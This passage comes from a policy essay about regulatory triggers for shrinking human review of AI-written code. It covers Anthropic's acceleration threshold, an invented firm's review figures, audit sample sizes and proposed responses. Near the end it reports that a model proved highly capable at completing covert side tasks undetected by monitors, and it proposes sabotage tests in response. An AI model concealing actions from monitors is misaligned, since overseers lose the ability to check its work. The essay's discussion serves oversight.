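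Anthropic may be only slightly below the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in capability. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold. For Mythos 5.1, however, Anthropic described METR's external testing as consistent with its own assessment.

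A twofold acceleration means that research advances twice as fast, which is much harder to achieve than each person getting twice as much done. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, stresses this distinction. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with four spent writing code, three waiting for experiments to run and three on human review. If AI writes the code four times as fast, the project takes seven weeks, so progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. To double the pace, the company would have to finish in five weeks, which it could do by cutting review from three weeks to one. The company would then reach the threshold only after cutting most of its review.

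Showing that a gain is "AI-attributable" is also difficult. A company's progress might double in a year when it also bought far more computing power. Chan and colleagues warn that a standard measure of progress, the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score, can't separate the effects of better algorithms, better data and larger training runs. Somebody has to estimate AI's share of the gain and decide how many months it must last to count as sustained.

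Anthropic has reworded the threshold. Chan and colleagues quote a version about compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. SiliconANGLE quotes the August report as referring to a doubling "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He also expects that any leading developer would change a threshold if its model technically crossed it in a way that seemed harmless.

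That is a good argument for letting someone else set the threshold. Under ARI's plan, the regulator would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. Updates could relax technical requirements but never reduce the margin of safety. But developers would have to state their thresholds in terms of model behaviour or evaluation results, so a framework could meet that requirement without a threshold for human review.

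One advantage of capability thresholds is that they can give earlier warning. CSET points out that AI systems can do a task before companies rely on them for it, whereas signs from inside a company tend to appear after the events they reflect. This favours Anthropic's test about substituting for researchers over its test about speed, because a company can observe an acceleration only after it has begun.

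### How the triggers treat the invented firm

The table shows how each trigger would respond to the firm's second quarter. The thresholds are invented, except for the pairing and the acceleration test.

| Trigger | Second quarter | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Review share below 50% | 30% | Yes |
| Review share below 25% | 30% | No |
| Average review under ten minutes | 15 minutes | No |
| Review share down by more than ten points in a quarter | Down 30 points | Yes |
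| Average review time down by more than a quarter | Down by half | Yes |
| Volume up by half and review time per change down by half | Volume up fourfold, time down by three-quarters | Yes |
| More AI in high-stakes decisions and more defects | No figures on decisions; missed errors up from 2.6% to 4.1% | Cannot tell |
| Sustained twofold acceleration because of AI | Four times as many code changes; pace of research unknown | Cannot tell |

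The triggers based on change are the most clearly met, and checking them requires only records of what the AI produced and who reviewed it. A count of code changes can't replace the acceleration test, because most of the extra 30,000 changes might have been trivial. Even with the right data, the acceleration test might not be met while human review disappeared.

### What a sample of 400 can show

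A firm with complete logs can calculate its review share exactly, but it can only estimate its defect rate, because finding defects means checking finished work carefully and nobody will do that for all 40,000 changes.

Suppose an auditor checks 400 randomly chosen changes and finds eight with a defect. The estimated defect rate is 2%. If a regulator had set a trigger at 3%, the firm would appear safely below it.

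But the sample could easily have come from a firm with a higher rate. If the true rate were 3.9%, an auditor would expect about 15.6 defects in 400 changes, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. Eight defects would be just under two standard deviations below that average, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. If the true rate were 1.0%, eight would be about as far above the average. Wilson's method, which uses this reasoning, therefore gives a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 3.9%. Since the 3% trigger is well inside that range, the auditor can't tell from this sample whether the firm's true rate is above or below it.

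With 400 changes and a trigger at 3%, the possible results fall into three groups:

- Five defects or fewer would put the whole interval below 3%.
- Nineteen or more would put the whole interval above 3%.
- Anything from six to 18 would leave the question open.

Sampling would often fail to show that the invented firm was over the limit. Its true rate in the second quarter was 4.1%, clearly above the limit, yet a sample of 400 would have only about a 29% chance of containing 19 or more defects. This optimistically assumes that the auditor spots every defect.

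The regulator could act on the estimate alone and set off the trigger at 12 defects, an estimated rate of exactly 3%. That rule would catch the excessive rate in the firm's second quarter about nine times in ten. It would also set off the trigger about one time in three in the first quarter, when the true rate was an acceptable 2.6%.

A larger sample would narrow the interval. If the estimate stayed at 2%, the auditor would need to check about 1,120 changes to bring the top of the interval down to 3%. At 15 minutes each, that would take 280 hours, compared with 100 hours for 400 changes. A sensible rule would start with 400 and require more only if the result fell in the uncertain range. The regulator should set the rule beforehand, or each side will choose the interpretation of the eight defects that it prefers.

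### Whether less human review is a warning

A fall in the share of AI work that humans review would do no harm if the AI made fewer errors or something else caught them. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI might become less error-prone than people, and that AI tools might check work better or more cheaply than people can. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical or socially unacceptable with human staff.

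They compare AI tools for oversight to higher-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software than they could in assembly language (instructions close to those the processor runs) and still have it behave roughly as intended. Few programmers now read the instructions a compiler produces from their code. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a compiler follows fixed rules that many people have tested for years, whereas an AI agent has to interpret a request and may handle the same request differently the next time.

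AI checking could still make a large difference. The blog Winsome Marketing, relaying Anthropic's account, reported that an automated Claude reviewer catches roughly a third of bugs before they reach production. If the invented firm had run a similar reviewer over all 40,000 changes in its second quarter, the reviewer would have caught about 667 of the 2,000 errors. People reviewing 30% of the changes for 15 minutes each would then have caught another 240, assuming the remaining errors were a typical mix. About 1,090 errors would have remained, or 2.7% of all changes, almost the same rate as in the first quarter.

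In that case, the review share and the length of each review would both have halved, with hardly any effect on the quality of an average change. The number of errors in the firm's software would still have risen from 260 to about 1,090. Whether that matters depends on what the errors can do. The increase would be a nuisance if the errors were cosmetic, but if they were security holes, attackers would have about four times as many ways to break in.

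A firm can't support this argument with its own review records, which may look better simply because people check less. It needs independent evidence of its error rate, preferably from outsiders who thoroughly check a random sample of finished work. Chan and colleagues add that existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones. A test suite that programmers built around their own habits might miss unfamiliar faults.

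There is some evidence that informed people still catch errors that others miss. When experts and Anthropic staff tested Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and guessed figures for yields and doses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. This is only indirect evidence about code, and the testers used a version without the usual safeguards, which may have made such errors more common. But it suggests that replacing expert reviewers with inexpert ones could let more errors through, even if the same share of work were reviewed.

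AI monitors may miss covert actions by the models they monitor. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A defect audit might miss deliberate concealment too, so developers would also need controlled sabotage tests.

A firm could also be right that AI has made human review less necessary but support the claim badly. METR judged Anthropic's February risk report to be right but badly supported, and recommended that Anthropic report more sources of evidence, including some that would give earlier warning. A firm that says a fall in the share of work humans review is harmless should have to report such evidence too.

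A fall in the review share seems a good reason to ask for an independent error rate, but not enough to conclude that anything has gone wrong. An auditor who needs to check 1,120 changes to test the error rate against a 3% trigger needs about that many whether the AI made 40,000 changes (2.8% of the total) or 400,000 (0.28%). A firm could therefore let its ordinary review share fall a long way and still know its average error rate, as long as it chose the sample at random and checked it properly. The sample would not reliably catch a rare disaster, so people should still examine every output where one mistake could be catastrophic.

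### What should happen when a trigger fires

The less reliable a trigger is, the milder its consequence should be. The mildest is requiring an explanation. The invented firm might have to state within a few days why its review share had halved, what kinds of change went unreviewed, and what it knew about errors in them. This would be a small burden if the alarm was false, so it suits triggers based on a rate of change. Firms might send the same uninformative explanation every time, but the regulator could require an outside estimate of the error rate with it.

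An inspection would make sense if the explanation was weak or if several indicators had worsened together. Inspectors could take the larger sample that a 3% trigger needs. Under ARI's plan, the findings could also influence the next set of safety standards.

A limit on unreviewed work would deal with the problem more directly than either. Suppose the regulator allowed the firm to use 10,000 unreviewed changes a quarter. With 3,000 hours for review and 30 minutes per change, people could review 6,000, so the AI could make 16,000 changes in total. To use all 40,000, the firm would have to review 30,000, which would take 15,000 hours at the same pace. It could hire more reviewers, delegate less, or persuade the regulator to raise the limit by showing a low error rate. This seems better than a fixed floor because it restricts the number of unchecked changes, which is more closely related to the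 harm, and gives the firm a reason to collect good evidence. The regulator would still have to check that the firm wasn't rushing its reviews.

A pause is the most disruptive response because it would stop useful work along with risky work, possibly including research on making AI safer. US banking law requires action when a bank's capital ratio falls, but the share of AI work that humans review is too poorly defined to justify an automatic pause.

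Developers' frameworks could still require a halt. ARI wants them to include conditions for stopping, such as pausing further development or deployment during a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. If a developer had listed human review as a safeguard, a disagreement over whether 15 minutes was long enough could stop its work. A condition this strict might persuade developers to leave human review out of their frameworks unless the federal standards required it.

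Crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds has a less definite result, because Anthropic may decide that the measures already in place keep the risk low. For the invented firm, an explanation and a larger audit would be the natural first steps. If the audit confirmed an error rate of 4.1%, the regulator could allow unreviewed changes only in ordinary software. A pause would be easier to justify if the 28,000 unreviewed changes included code for training the firm's next model.
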